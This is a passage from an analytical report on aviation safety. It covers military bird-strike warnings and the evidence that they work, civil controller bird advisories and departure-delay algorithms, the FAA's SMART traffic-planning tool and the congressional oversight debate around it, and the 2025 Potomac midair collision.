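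Researchers fit these operational models to past data, but van Gasteren and colleagues call them regression and ensemble models, not machine learning. The distinction is partly conventional, since some ensembles use machine-learning methods and others use ordinary statistics.

Two other forecasts clearly use machine learning. In the United States, researchers trained a model on 23 years of spring migration recorded by 143 weather radars (BirdCast, *Researchers predict the movements of millions of birds across the United States*). The model accounted for 80% of the variation in migration intensity.

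A European research model called FluxRGNN uses a neural network to make 72-hour forecasts of night migration. *Learning to predict spatiotemporal movement dynamics from weather radar networks* (2022) describes how it divides the map into cells, each containing the points closest to one radar. It then keeps a running account of the birds in each cell:

birds at the next step = birds now + arrivals from neighbouring cells − departures to them + take-offs − landings

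The network learns how weather and location affect these movements. It has an advantage over a model that treats each radar separately, because birds that leave one cell must enter another. FluxRGNN forecast migration better than models that used only environmental conditions, and it predicted flight direction with 87% accuracy.

An air force also needs to know how often a forecast puts the density on the wrong side of a limit, which neither the 80% nor the 87% measures. If the true density is 30 birds per cubic kilometre and the forecast is 50% too high, the predicted value is 7 instead of 6. Under Dutch rules, that error turns a warning into a restriction. Radar measurements on the day can correct the forecast, but by then the squadron may already have moved its flights.

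### Whether closures prevent strikes

The best-known figure on the effect of these systems is that bird strikes are 45% less frequent in countries that have them. It comes from four air forces between 1991 and 2000:

| Air force | Warning system | Damaging strikes per 10,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| France | No | 6.59 |
| Britain | No | 8.34 |
| Germany | Yes | 4.84 |
| Netherlands | Yes | 3.35 |

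The average was 7.47 without a system and 4.10 with one, a difference of 45%. It counts only damaging strikes, which van Gasteren and colleagues consider more reliable data because crews are more likely to report them. It also gives each country equal weight. Weighting countries by the flying hours implied by the paper's cost estimates reduces the difference to about 40%. The University of Amsterdam's *FlySafe service to observe bird migration and reduce bird strikes* repeats the 45% as a general finding about countries with such systems, without mentioning that it rests on four air forces in the 1990s.

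Four countries are too few to show that the warnings caused the difference. Even if warnings had no effect, the two countries with warning systems would have a one-in-six chance of having the two lowest rates. The comparison assumes that the risk would otherwise have been similar, because all four air forces commonly flew low and within the same bird migration system. But they may have differed in their aircraft, in how much of their flying was near coasts or wetlands, and in what they counted as damage. Flying height also varies. In a conference presentation, Van Gasteren gives the usual minimum altitude for jets as 1,500 feet in Germany, 1,200 in the Netherlands and 1,000 in Belgium, with special routes as low as 250 feet.

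Changes over time within one country avoid some of these problems. These are the damaging strikes per 10,000 flight hours:

| Period | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 7.2 | – |
| 1980–1989 | 8.5 | 7.5 (from 1984) |
| 1990–1999 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000–2009 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2010–2016 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The Netherlands introduced electronic bird counting in 1978, but its rate of bird strikes per flight hour rose in the following decade. The rate fell sharply in the 1990s, when maps replaced telex messages and more warnings reached pilots in time. This is consistent with warnings working only when pilots receive them. But the Cold War also ended around then, and air forces may have changed how and where they trained. If they flew less at low altitude, the rate would have fallen even without bird warnings.

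Israel's experience is similar. In 1983 its air force introduced Bird-Plagued Zones, areas with a high risk of strikes, and it extended the rules after severe accidents in 1995 and 1997. It lost seven fighters to birds between 1968 and 1997 and none from 1998 to 2016. At the earlier rate, it would have lost four or five more, and the chance of losing none would have been about 1%. These figures assume that the amount of flying stayed constant, which outsiders cannot check because Israel keeps its flight hours secret.

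The share of Israeli bird strikes that caused damage fell from 75% in the 1970s to 15% in the 1980s. Better reporting of harmless strikes may explain part of that fall, since total reports rose from 246 to 364. But it cannot explain the drop in the number of damaging strikes from 185 to 56.

Denmark could provide a better test because it stopped publishing BIRDTAMs in 2008, so researchers could check whether its strike rate then rose compared with its neighbours' rates. Van Gasteren and colleagues report Danish warnings but not Danish strikes. Researchers could also measure how much extra risk pilots take in the Netherlands, where they may continue at BIRDTAM values 5 and 6, by comparing those flights with flights at value 4.

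Closures almost certainly prevent some strikes, because an aircraft that stays out of a dense layer of birds cannot hit them. The evidence is also consistent with a large effect, but the 45% estimate is uncertain.

### What the closures cost in training

The limit a country sets strongly affects how much flying time it loses. Van Gasteren and colleagues applied the BIRDTAM scale to round-the-clock data from two weather radars for 2013 to 2016. In an average year, the radar at De Bilt, in the central Netherlands, measured values of 5 or more for 2,187 hours, but only 77 of those hours reached 7 or 8. At Wideumont, in south-east Belgium, the figures were 943 and 188 hours. If the Netherlands adopted the Belgian rule, the airspace around De Bilt would be closed at some altitudes for 28 times as long.

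Most of these hours fall outside the normal working day. Migration was heaviest in the first hours after sunset in March and October, and values of 7 or 8 occurred on 10% of October nights at De Bilt and 14% at Wideumont. They occurred in daytime on only about one day a month, in March, April and October. A limit of 7 would therefore disrupt little daytime training but make night exercises in October hard to plan.

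Under the cost-loss rule, a higher limit could be reasonable if postponing flights is expensive enough. About one strike in five damaged the aircraft, and van Gasteren and colleagues assume an average cost of $100,000 per damaging strike. With the frontal area assumed earlier, the expected damage per flight hour is about $760 at the Belgian limit of 10 birds per cubic kilometre and about $3,000 at the Dutch limit of 40. An air force should use the Belgian limit if postponing an hour's training costs $500, but if it costs $2,000, it should fly at 10 birds per cubic kilometre and not at 40. These estimates exclude the loss of a whole aircraft or its pilot, which would justify stricter limits, and may overstate the damage from small songbirds.

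No air force seems to have published how many training flights it has cancelled or moved because of birds. The European Space Agency, which funded FlySafe's development, reports that the Belgian and Dutch air forces found it effective and that it "significantly reduced the operational impact" of preventing bird strikes, but gives no figure for the reduction. The claim is plausible, since a forecast lets a squadron move a flight it would otherwise have to cancel at the last minute. The commander who closes the airspace answers for both the lost training and the damaged aircraft, so the same organisation bears both sides of the cost-loss calculation.

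### What civil controllers tell pilots

Civil pilots mostly meet birds close to an airport, where more than 80% of reported strikes happen, according to Transport Canada's *Chapter 9 — Solutions — Air Traffic Service Providers*. Canadian controllers must tell pilots where the birds are and, if known, their size or species, direction and altitude. Controllers normally rely on a sighting or a pilot's report. If radar alone shows what they believe is a flock, they should warn pilots that there may be birds.

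US controllers must give the location, type and direction of the birds. They repeat the report for 15 minutes or until they establish that the birds are no longer a threat.

None of these rules sets a number of birds at which flying must stop. Transport Canada says controllers can suggest that pilots delay take-off, change runway, fly more slowly or take another route. The captain may refuse to take off, the controller may withhold a clearance and the airport operator may close the runway, but a caution does not require any of them to do so.

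Copying the military rule would be expensive for a civil airport. Under the Belgian limit, the birds measured at Wideumont would close an airport for up to 11% of the year, and airlines cannot postpone flights to a quieter week. Low-flying fighters also face a greater risk per hour than airliners do. Civil airports rely mainly on making the area unattractive to birds and scaring away those that come.

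The advice also goes out of date quickly. In 1993, an airport manager at Calgary found 200 to 300 gulls near the end of a runway at 5:37 a.m. and drove them away with fireworks and a truck horn. From 6:00, the recorded information for pilots warned of birds. At 6:36 the manager saw that the gulls had returned, but two airliners landed around that time and neither crew reported birds. At 7:00 the controller left the warning out of the new recording. The crew of a Boeing 737 listened to it a few minutes later. Their aircraft then hit several birds, which Transport Canada blames on "too many assumptions by too many people".

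Controllers told FAA researchers that some airports may play recorded messages about nearby birds 24 hours a day, with no time, place or altitude. A constant warning has perfect recall because it is in effect whenever birds are present, but it gives pilots no reason to treat one approach differently from the next.

### Muan, 29 December 2024

A Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 was approaching Muan in South Korea when the tower warned its crew about birds. The preliminary report that South Korea's Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board published in January 2025 gives this sequence:

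| Local time | Seconds after the caution | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:57:50 | 0 | The tower cautions the crew about bird activity |
| 08:58:11 | 21 | The pilots discuss birds they can see below the aircraft |
| 08:58:50 | 60 | Both flight recorders stop, with the aircraft at about 500 feet and 1.1 nautical miles from the runway |
| 08:58:56 | 66 | The crew declares an emergency, reporting a bird strike during a go-around |

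The aircraft later landed on its belly and hit an embankment beyond the runway, killing 179 of the 181 people on board.

### Showing birds on the controller's screen

Better information would at least let controllers tell pilots where the birds are. Hale (2024) reports that controllers at Seattle-Tacoma and Dallas-Fort Worth learned about birds mainly from pilots and had little contact with airport staff about them. Both airports had bird radars by 2016, but these were for the wildlife staff. In 2006, the FAA, the US Air Force and Transport Canada drew up a plan for a network of airport bird radars with real-time warnings, to be ready within ten years. Flight Safety Foundation reports that they shelved the plan that year.

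In March 2015, the FAA tested four ways of giving bird information to tower controllers. Hale and Koros (2016), in *Wildlife Surveillance Concept Human-in-the-Loop Laboratory Demonstration*, describe how six participants came to a simulated Philadelphia tower. The researchers excluded one who was not currently certified to work in a tower, which left five. Each worked four 40-minute runs:

- In the *baseline* run, controllers heard about birds only from pilots, as they do now.
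- In the *target* run, a symbol on the radar screen showed the birds' position, direction, height and speed.
- In the *text* run, a short message on the screen gave the affected runway, the birds' height and their rough location. A two-second parrot call announced each new message.
- In the *supervisor* run, a supervisor handed the controller the same short message on a strip of paper.

All five controllers wanted better bird information. Three preferred the target, two preferred the text, and four liked the supervisor's notes least. They doubted that a busy supervisor would always pass the message on, and did not want to share responsibility for it. One group suggested showing text by default and letting controllers call up the target when they had time, and the other group liked the idea.

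The controllers' overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four methods, but they said birds contributed less to their workload with the target or text than with pilot reports. But one controller treated the bird symbols too much like aircraft. Expert observers gave the target run the lowest average score for handling bird information, 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for the baseline, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

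Controllers made fewer radio calls about birds with each of the new methods. Hale and Koros report the difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 4.2%, but that figure comes from an approximation that works poorly for small groups. If a new method made no difference, all five controllers would still change in the same direction in 2 cases out of 32, or 6.25%, so an exact version of the test could not reach the usual 5% threshold with only five people.

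The experiment changed the rules along with the display. In the baseline run, controllers had to repeat bird reports for 15 minutes and ask later crews whether the birds were still there. In the other runs, the researchers lifted both requirements and showed only birds likely to affect an aircraft. The change in rules alone could explain much of the fall in radio calls.

The simulation cannot show whether better information prevents strikes, because the birds followed a script, the displayed positions were always right, and the researchers did not count avoided collisions. Controllers in an earlier FAA study had asked for research to quantify the safety benefit.

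### Holding a departure until the birds have passed

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology have tested a system that would advise the tower to delay a take-off. The algorithm compares the predicted paths of each departing aircraft and nearby birds. If it predicts a collision, it holds the aircraft on the ground until its path is clear. As with the go-around predictions at Munich, the controller only has to withhold a clearance, so a short warning can be enough.

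Metz, Mühlhausen and colleagues (2019), in *What is the potential of a bird strike advisory system?*, simulated a single-runway airport with three levels of traffic and bird movements from all four seasons. They first gave the software the exact future path of every bird and aircraft, so it could prevent every strike on a departing aircraft with the shortest possible delay. Even with this information, the system reduced the runway's capacity, but by an amount they considered reasonable. Their first estimate was that airlines would save money overall.

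Real birds turn, climb and land without notice. Metz, Ellerbroek and colleagues later ran many randomised simulations with varying amounts of air traffic and numbers of birds (*The Efficacy of Operational Bird Strike Prevention*, 2021). They again found a strong safety benefit, but only if the software could predict bird movements precisely. Delays remained tolerable except when an airport was close to capacity and many birds were present.

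An example with invented figures shows why precision matters. A bird flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in a minute, so if the software has its direction wrong by 10 degrees, the bird ends up about 160 metres to one side of its predicted position. To allow for such errors, the software might have to protect a zone 300 metres wide and 100 metres high. An airliner 35 metres wide and 12 metres high fills about 1.4% of that zone. If the bird is equally likely to be anywhere in the zone, only about one delay in 70 would prevent a collision, whereas every delay would if the prediction were perfect.

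If each delay costs €100, a strike would have to cost more than about €7,000 on average for the delays to save money. A goose or a flock of gulls might easily do that much damage, but a single swallow would not. This supports Metz and colleagues' recommendation to delay aircraft only for large birds and flocks.

Delays also spread at a busy airport. Suppose a runway can handle one departure every two minutes. Holding one aircraft for a minute does not affect the next if departures are scheduled three minutes apart, but if they are scheduled two minutes apart, every aircraft behind it leaves a minute late until there is a gap in the schedule. Metz (2021), in *Air Traffic Control Advisory System for the Prevention of Bird Strikes*, argues that a well-adjusted system would still save money, but accepts that there is a trade-off between safety and capacity.

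These simulations included no human controllers, so they don't indicate how many would hold an aircraft on the software's advice with a queue behind it. The airline would see the cost of every delay but would not know when one had prevented a strike. A tower controller would also have to defend each delay individually, without the published limit that a military commander can cite. An agreed threshold for large birds and flocks would give controllers similar support.

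The method would also not help arriving aircraft, which cannot wait on the ground until the birds have gone. An aircraft that goes around to avoid the birds may climb into them.

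## The FAA's SMART system: forecasts hours ahead, decisions made locally

US air traffic managers delay flights every day because of forecasts, usually of storms or of more arrivals than an airport can handle. On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), planning software that looks for congestion hours, days or weeks ahead and recommends changes. Officials call it AI, which here probably means machine learning. Each recommendation passes through two FAA offices before it reaches a local air traffic facility, whose managers may reject it.

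### How traffic managers restrict flights

Traffic managers prefer to delay flights before departure because an aircraft waiting at its gate burns almost no fuel and needs little attention from controllers. They have four main ways to do this.

A *ground stop*, which holds departures on the ground, needs almost no forecasting, because managers can impose it as soon as something goes wrong. On 13 November 2026, one covered the whole country for more than four hours. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that a contractor installing a router in Arkansas had set off a flood of messages that overloaded ageing copper lines. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy decided to impose the stop. The FAA knew only that the system was overloaded and that a failure would endanger lives.

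A *ground delay program* spreads arrivals out instead of stopping them. Traffic managers estimate how many aircraft the destination can land each hour and give every flight a landing slot, normally in the order of the schedule. The slot determines when the flight may leave:

departure time = landing slot − flying time

Suppose fog will cut an airport's capacity from 40 landings an hour to 30 from 4 p.m., and airlines have scheduled 80 arrivals between 4 and 6 and none after that. At the lower rate, 80 aircraft need 2 hours and 40 minutes to land. The last one is 40 minutes late, but it waits at its departure gate instead of circling. If the fog clears at 5, the airport can land more aircraft than are on their way, and the unused slots are lost. Long flights are the hardest to plan for because managers have to delay a three-hour flight more than three hours before it lands, when the forecast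 is least certain.

A *reroute* sends flights around a storm or crowded airspace. The new route may need more fuel, so airlines want to know about it before they fuel the aircraft. With *spacing*, a facility asks its neighbour to deliver aircraft at least a set distance apart. At 420 knots, 42 aircraft arrive per hour if they are 10 miles apart, and 21 if they are 20 miles apart. The neighbour has to slow aircraft, turn them or hold back departures to create the gaps, so spacing moves some of the work to other controllers.

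### What SMART forecasts

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Pope (2026) explains in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that it helps planners anticipate where demand could exceed capacity and find flights to reroute before congestion builds. Officials also say that it predicts "conflicts", by which they seem to mean too many flights competing for the same airspace or runway, not two aircraft about to collide. According to MeriTalk, SMART gives the FAA and airlines a shared view of these constraints before flights depart and updates its forecasts as conditions change.

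The useful lead time depends on the cause of the congestion. Nobody can forecast a thunderstorm 45 days ahead, but airlines have published most of their schedules by then, so software can count how many flights would need the same runway in the same 15 minutes. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Duffy describes spotting such a problem 45 days ahead and moving some flights a little later or up to 10 minutes earlier.

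Moving flights in the schedule can improve delay statistics without getting passengers to their destinations sooner. Suppose a flight usually lands 10 minutes late because of a queue. If the airline schedules it 10 minutes later and it lands at the same time as before, it counts as on time. The airline may still save fuel, and passengers can plan better.

Little is publicly known about SMART's models. Phillip Buckendorf heads Air Space Intelligence, the Boston company that builds SMART. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), he compares the system to a chess program that helps traffic managers see four or five moves ahead. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that Duffy has called it "dumb AI". Neither description gives the type of model or its error rate. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026),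 lawmakers asked which models SMART uses, how the FAA validated them, and how they perform in severe weather or with degraded data.

Other lawmakers fear that SMART could "hallucinate" safety-critical information, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. The term usually refers to language models producing fluent but invented statements. A traffic-forecasting model is more likely to give a plausible but wrong number, especially in conditions that were rare in its training data. Outsiders would need to know which models SMART uses before deciding which failure to test for.

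### One recommendation, three offices

Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them on to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, and local managers decide whether to carry them out.

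Neither Ryan nor Pope gives a time for any of these steps, so the times in this example are invented. At 1 p.m., SMART predicts that a storm will block the usual route into Reagan National Airport at 5 p.m. That is a lead time of four hours, but a reroute before departure has an earlier deadline:

time for approvals = lead time − flying time − time to prepare the flight

Suppose an airline needs to settle the route and fuel an hour before departure. For a flight of an hour and a half that is due at 5 p.m., the three offices have a total of 90 minutes after SMART makes its prediction. If each takes 15 minutes, they finish with 45 minutes to spare. For a flight of two and a half hours due at the same time, they have only 30 minutes and finish 15 minutes too late. A five-hour flight is already in the air when SMART makes its prediction. A late recommendation may still be usable, but the airline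 may have to change a flight plan and add fuel at the last minute, or a controller may have to reroute the aircraft in flight.

Sending recommendations straight to local facilities would save time, but each office can catch errors that the others might miss. The Command Center can see whether a reroute would overload another region, and the local facility knows if a controller has gone home sick or a radio is unreliable. A deadline for each step would keep these checks while limiting the delay. A recommendation should probably expire if the local facility doesn't reply in time, because treating silence as acceptance would take the decision away from facilities that were too busy to answer.

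Local managers' right to refuse SMART's suggestions may also have limits. If the Command Center issued a ground stop based on a SMART forecast, a local manager presumably could not decline it, because a ground stop overrides all other traffic measures. In an emergency order, the FAA (2025) claimed wide legal authority to manage air traffic for the safety of aircraft and the efficient use of airspace. It therefore seems to let local managers reject SMART's suggestions as a matter of policy, not because it lacks the power to overrule them.

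Formally, a local manager who rejects a recommendation is responsible for that decision, but it is unclear who would hold the manager accountable. The October letter asks how the FAA documents overrides, whether it records them in its national traffic management log, and whether staff can still override a recommendation after their facility's leaders have accepted it. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that lawmakers also want to know how the FAA would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident.

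Without such a record, rejecting is the safer choice for the manager. If she accepts a reroute and the next sector becomes overloaded, the overload is easy to trace to her decision, but if she rejects it and flights wait, the delay looks as if the weather caused it. Logging every rejection would correct this imbalance. But if her superiors questioned only the rejections, she might start accepting recommendations she thinks are wrong.

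Airline dispatchers and captains can also refuse to release a flight, but that doesn't entitle them to depart when they like. Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that days before the launch airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out of SMART. Airlines have more control in the use Bedford described on 1 December. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he said the FAA was validating SMART with airlines to help them choose better routes for the flight plans they submit.

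### A 90-day evaluation and a 50-day expansion

The rollout went from contract to nationwide use in less than five months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The Department of Transportation announces a contract with Air Space Intelligence, worth about $875 million over 12 years |
| 21 September | Limited use begins around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to suspend SMART and answer questions by 19 October |
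| 13 October | 23 House Democrats ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate |
| 10 November | The FAA announces expansion to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask what data justified the expansion |
| 1 December | Bedford tells a House subcommittee that the FAA is still validating SMART |

The October letter describes a 90-day evaluation planned before nationwide deployment. It was due to run until 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART after 50 days. Bedford told the subcommittee that the aviation industry had asked to test SMART on routes outside the capital region. The request was reasonable, since flights to Washington cross the airspace of many other centres. It was a reason to collect more data, but it doesn't show that the first results were good. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show that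 SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none, saying instead that the effort had its own safety officer and that the software was separate from controllers' systems. Unless the FAA had set a benchmark privately, no particular result from the first 50 days would have counted against expanding.

### What 180 rerouted flights leave out

When the FAA announced the expansion, it said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is 3.6 flights a day and 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The three airports handle roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings a day, so SMART helped reroute fewer than one in 500. A small number is understandable for a limited trial, but 180 flights are too few to show how SMART performs in rare conditions such as a severe storm.

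The figures don't include how many recommendations SMART made. If it made 200, people accepted 90% of them, but if it made 2,000, they accepted only 9%. The figures also leave out any delays to other flights. An aircraft that saves 10 minutes by moving to a shorter route may join a queue there and delay the aircraft behind it.

The most serious omission is a comparison group. Dispatchers and traffic managers already reroute flights around storms, and they might have found some of the same routes without SMART. The FAA could test this by withholding a random half of the recommendations that its specialists approve. Suppose flight times on comparable trips have a standard deviation of 30 minutes (an invented figure). With 180 flights in each group, the margin of error for the difference in average flight time would be about 6 minutes, so most such trials would detect a real saving of 10 minutes.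 Because one rerouted flight can affect others, randomly choosing which days to use SMART would be better, although it would take longer.

The early expansion made that evaluation harder. Until November, regions without SMART could have served as a rough comparison for Washington. The FAA can still compare days with and without SMART, but only if it switches off the recommendations on some days.

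Bedford told the subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could check this by running SMART on the data available that day and recording when it first predicts the storm's arrival. A correct prediction three hours ahead might have kept most of the 19 flights from diverting, but by half an hour ahead, many of them would already have been in the air.

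### How often dispatchers accept similar advice

Air Space Intelligence already sells airlines a similar tool called Flyways, which recommends routes to dispatchers. In 2021, Alaska Airlines and the company reported that Flyways found possible improvements for 64% of the airline's main-fleet flights during a six-month trial. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. The airline estimated an average saving of 5.3 minutes and a total fuel saving of 480,000 gallons.

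The acceptance rate suggests that the dispatchers were not approving whatever the software proposed. As with controllers' overrides, the 68% of recommendations they rejected were not necessarily bad, because a dispatcher may reject a good route for lack of time or because she expects controllers to refuse it. The figures come from the supplier and its customer, both of which had an interest in the trial's success.

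SMART's recommendations need approval from three offices instead of one dispatcher. If each office approved 70% of the recommendations it received, all three would approve about 34%, close to the share accepted in the Flyways trial. A local facility's own records would still show 70%, so the FAA should measure acceptance from the first office onwards.

Traffic managers may also have more reason than dispatchers to reject a recommendation. A dispatcher plans for one airline, which gets the savings if the new route works. A traffic manager may have to delay one airline's flight to help another's, and has to consider the controllers who will handle both.

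### A tool against delay that can still affect safety

Officials present SMART as a way to cut delays and cancellations. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART "isn't meant to improve safety", unlike the software the FAA uses to search its records for accident hotspots. Other statements are less clear about whether SMART has a safety role. Duffy says it will reduce stress on controllers, and the FAA's *SMART One Pager* says that controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated and that "SMART helps them do that."

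SMART could help prevent too many aircraft from entering a sector at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sector's controllers can handle 15 aircraft. Traffic managers plan for 12 because the actual number varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2. The sector then exceeds its limit about 7% of the time. If SMART halved the forecast error and managers still planned for 12, the rate would fall to about 0.1%. Managers could instead plan for 13.5 aircraft, which would let more flights through and keep the risk at about 7%.

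Planning for 13.5 is dangerous if the forecast is no better than before, because the sector would then exceed its limit about 23% of the time. The controllers would still be responsible for separating the aircraft but would have less time for each one. The FAA's summary lists getting the most out of existing airspace capacity among SMART's aims, so the agency needs to measure the forecast error before it lets facilities reduce their margins.

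Traffic managers cannot easily catch such an error. A controller can check a conflict alert on radar, but a traffic manager cannot observe a sector four hours ahead, and nobody can compare 200 data streams by hand. The October letter cites research on over-reliance on automation, also called *automation bias*. Having hours to decide does little to prevent this if the people deciding have no independent forecast to check against.

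Bedford's main assurance is that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres. A software fault is therefore unlikely to directly disrupt the separation of aircraft. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled SMART out as a cause of the November ground stop, which came three days after the expansion, for the same reason. But a bad recommendation could still affect controllers' workload once managers have accepted it.

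Traffic managers can go back to their existing tools, so a SMART outage should matter little for now. That could change, because the same contract covers Flow Management Data and Services, a new system that includes SMART as an enhancement and is meant to replace the FAA's ageing traffic flow software. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that lawmakers have asked what backups would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed.

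### The dispute over the pace

Supporters argue that traffic managers need better tools and that people still make every decision. Buckendorf says the mapping apps on traffic managers' phones often predict better than the software they use at work. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes the head of United Airlines as saying that SMART could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather. Bedford also says in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that he wants the FAA to manage congestion itself instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want".

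Airlines seem to support SMART's goal more than its timetable. Before the launch, an FAA adviser said the agency's airline partners were telling it that it was going too fast, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*. The adviser's remark is better evidence of what airlines think than their chief executives' praise, because airlines depend on the FAA and have little to gain from criticising it in public. The original plan was cautious in one respect, since SMART was to start only with traffic above 24,000 feet.

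The controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in the design, testing or implementation of SMART and could not judge its effect on controllers. According to the October letter, frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. In November, lawmakers cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. If it did, that would weaken the FAA's main safeguard, which is that experienced people will reject bad recommendations.

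Some critics do not reject SMART itself. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for its immediate suspension on the day it launched. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries, but that he still signed the October letter and asked for controller feedback and independently verified testing.

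The lawmakers also asked whether the government considers SMART "high-impact" AI. A White House memorandum applies that label to AI in traffic control systems and requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and enough training for the people who use it. SMART should meet those requirements whatever its legal classification, because its recommendations change the number of aircraft that controllers have to separate. The FAA could argue that the label does not apply because SMART only plans traffic and does not control it.

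Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, calls SMART "a step in the right direction" but doubts that it will do much about the shortage of controllers, which forces many to work compulsory overtime. SMART's data include controller staffing, so it may predict that a sector will be short of staff on a busy afternoon. Traffic managers can then send fewer aircraft there, but the sector will still be short of staff. SMART also cannot prevent the failures behind some of the largest disruptions. On the day it launched, a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast.

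## The Washington helicopter route: years of data and no restriction

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The first causes listed in NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) are the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to act on warnings about the risk. Alarms in the tower and the airliner's cockpit came less than half a minute before the collision, but records of close encounters near the airport went back years. None of these warnings is known to have come from machine learning, though the FAA has since used it to look for other places with similar risks.

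The helicopter, a Black Hawk with a crew of three, was flying south on Route 4, which follows the east bank of the Potomac and limits helicopters to 200 feet. The airliner, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was landing on runway 33. Aircraft approaching that runway cross the same bank shortly before touchdown. In March 2025 the NTSB warned that a helicopter at 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft on the correct approach path. The gap could be smaller if the helicopter strayed from the bank.

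### The last two minutes

The jet's crew had planned to land on the main runway, but the controller asked them to switch to runway 33 to make room for departures.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away; they report it in sight, and he approves their request to keep clear of it by eye |
| 30 | The jet is turning towards runway 33 at about 500 feet |
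| 26 | A conflict alert begins in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the jet in sight; at about the same time, TCAS II calls "traffic, traffic" in the jet |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of its pilots presses a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks the instruction |
| 15 | The helicopter's instructor again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again leaves the crew to avoid it |
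| 6 | The instructor asks the pilot to move left, towards the bank |
| 1 | The jet's crew pulls the nose up |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet |

Normally the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Under *visual separation*, no minimum distance applies once a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The jet was one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the helicopter's instructor had not positively identified it. Another Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before he could see it, because the controller might otherwise have made him wait.

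The controller spoke 6 seconds after the conflict alert began, but he asked a question instead of ordering a turn, and he never warned the jet's crew. The NTSB believes that safety alerts to both crews could have led them to avoid the collision. They would still have had very little time, because the conflict alert gave only 26 seconds of warning. On the invented timings used earlier, people and aircraft need 28 seconds to respond.

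The alert also did little to convey how serious the conflict was. Three algorithms detect different kinds of conflict, but all trigger the same alert. The tower received five alerts in the 18 minutes before the collision, and controllers said they often got them for aircraft that were moving apart.

By then the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, including five helicopters, and he spent 60% of the last two minutes on the radio. Under the tower's procedures, a separate controller should normally have handled helicopters until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but the tower had combined the two jobs at 3:40 that afternoon. The evening supervisor had enough staff to separate them but saw no need.

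### What newer equipment could have changed

While the jet was descending below about 900 feet, its TCAS II could warn the crew of traffic but could not give instructions for avoiding it, and its display did not show which way the other aircraft was heading. The crew therefore had about 20 seconds to find a helicopter against the city lights while turning to land on a short runway. When investigators tried the approach in a simulator, one captain started looking for the traffic, found himself too high and abandoned the landing.

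The 900-foot limit exists partly because early equipment gave landing crews false alarms about aircraft waiting on the ground. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit.

The NTSB also simulated the encounter with the newer ACAS Xa, which would have issued the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier. With a lower altitude limit, it would also have told the jet's crew how to avoid the helicopter, reducing the risk of a collision by more than 90%. This is strong evidence that a better short-term warning could have helped, although it comes from one reconstructed encounter. A lower limit might cause more false alarms near runways, so the NTSB wants the FAA to establish that the lower limit is safe before requiring it. The jet could not have carried ACAS Xa, because manufacturers had not yet put any such system into service.

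The helicopter crew had tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets on these low routes, and their helmets could not receive the app's audible alerts.

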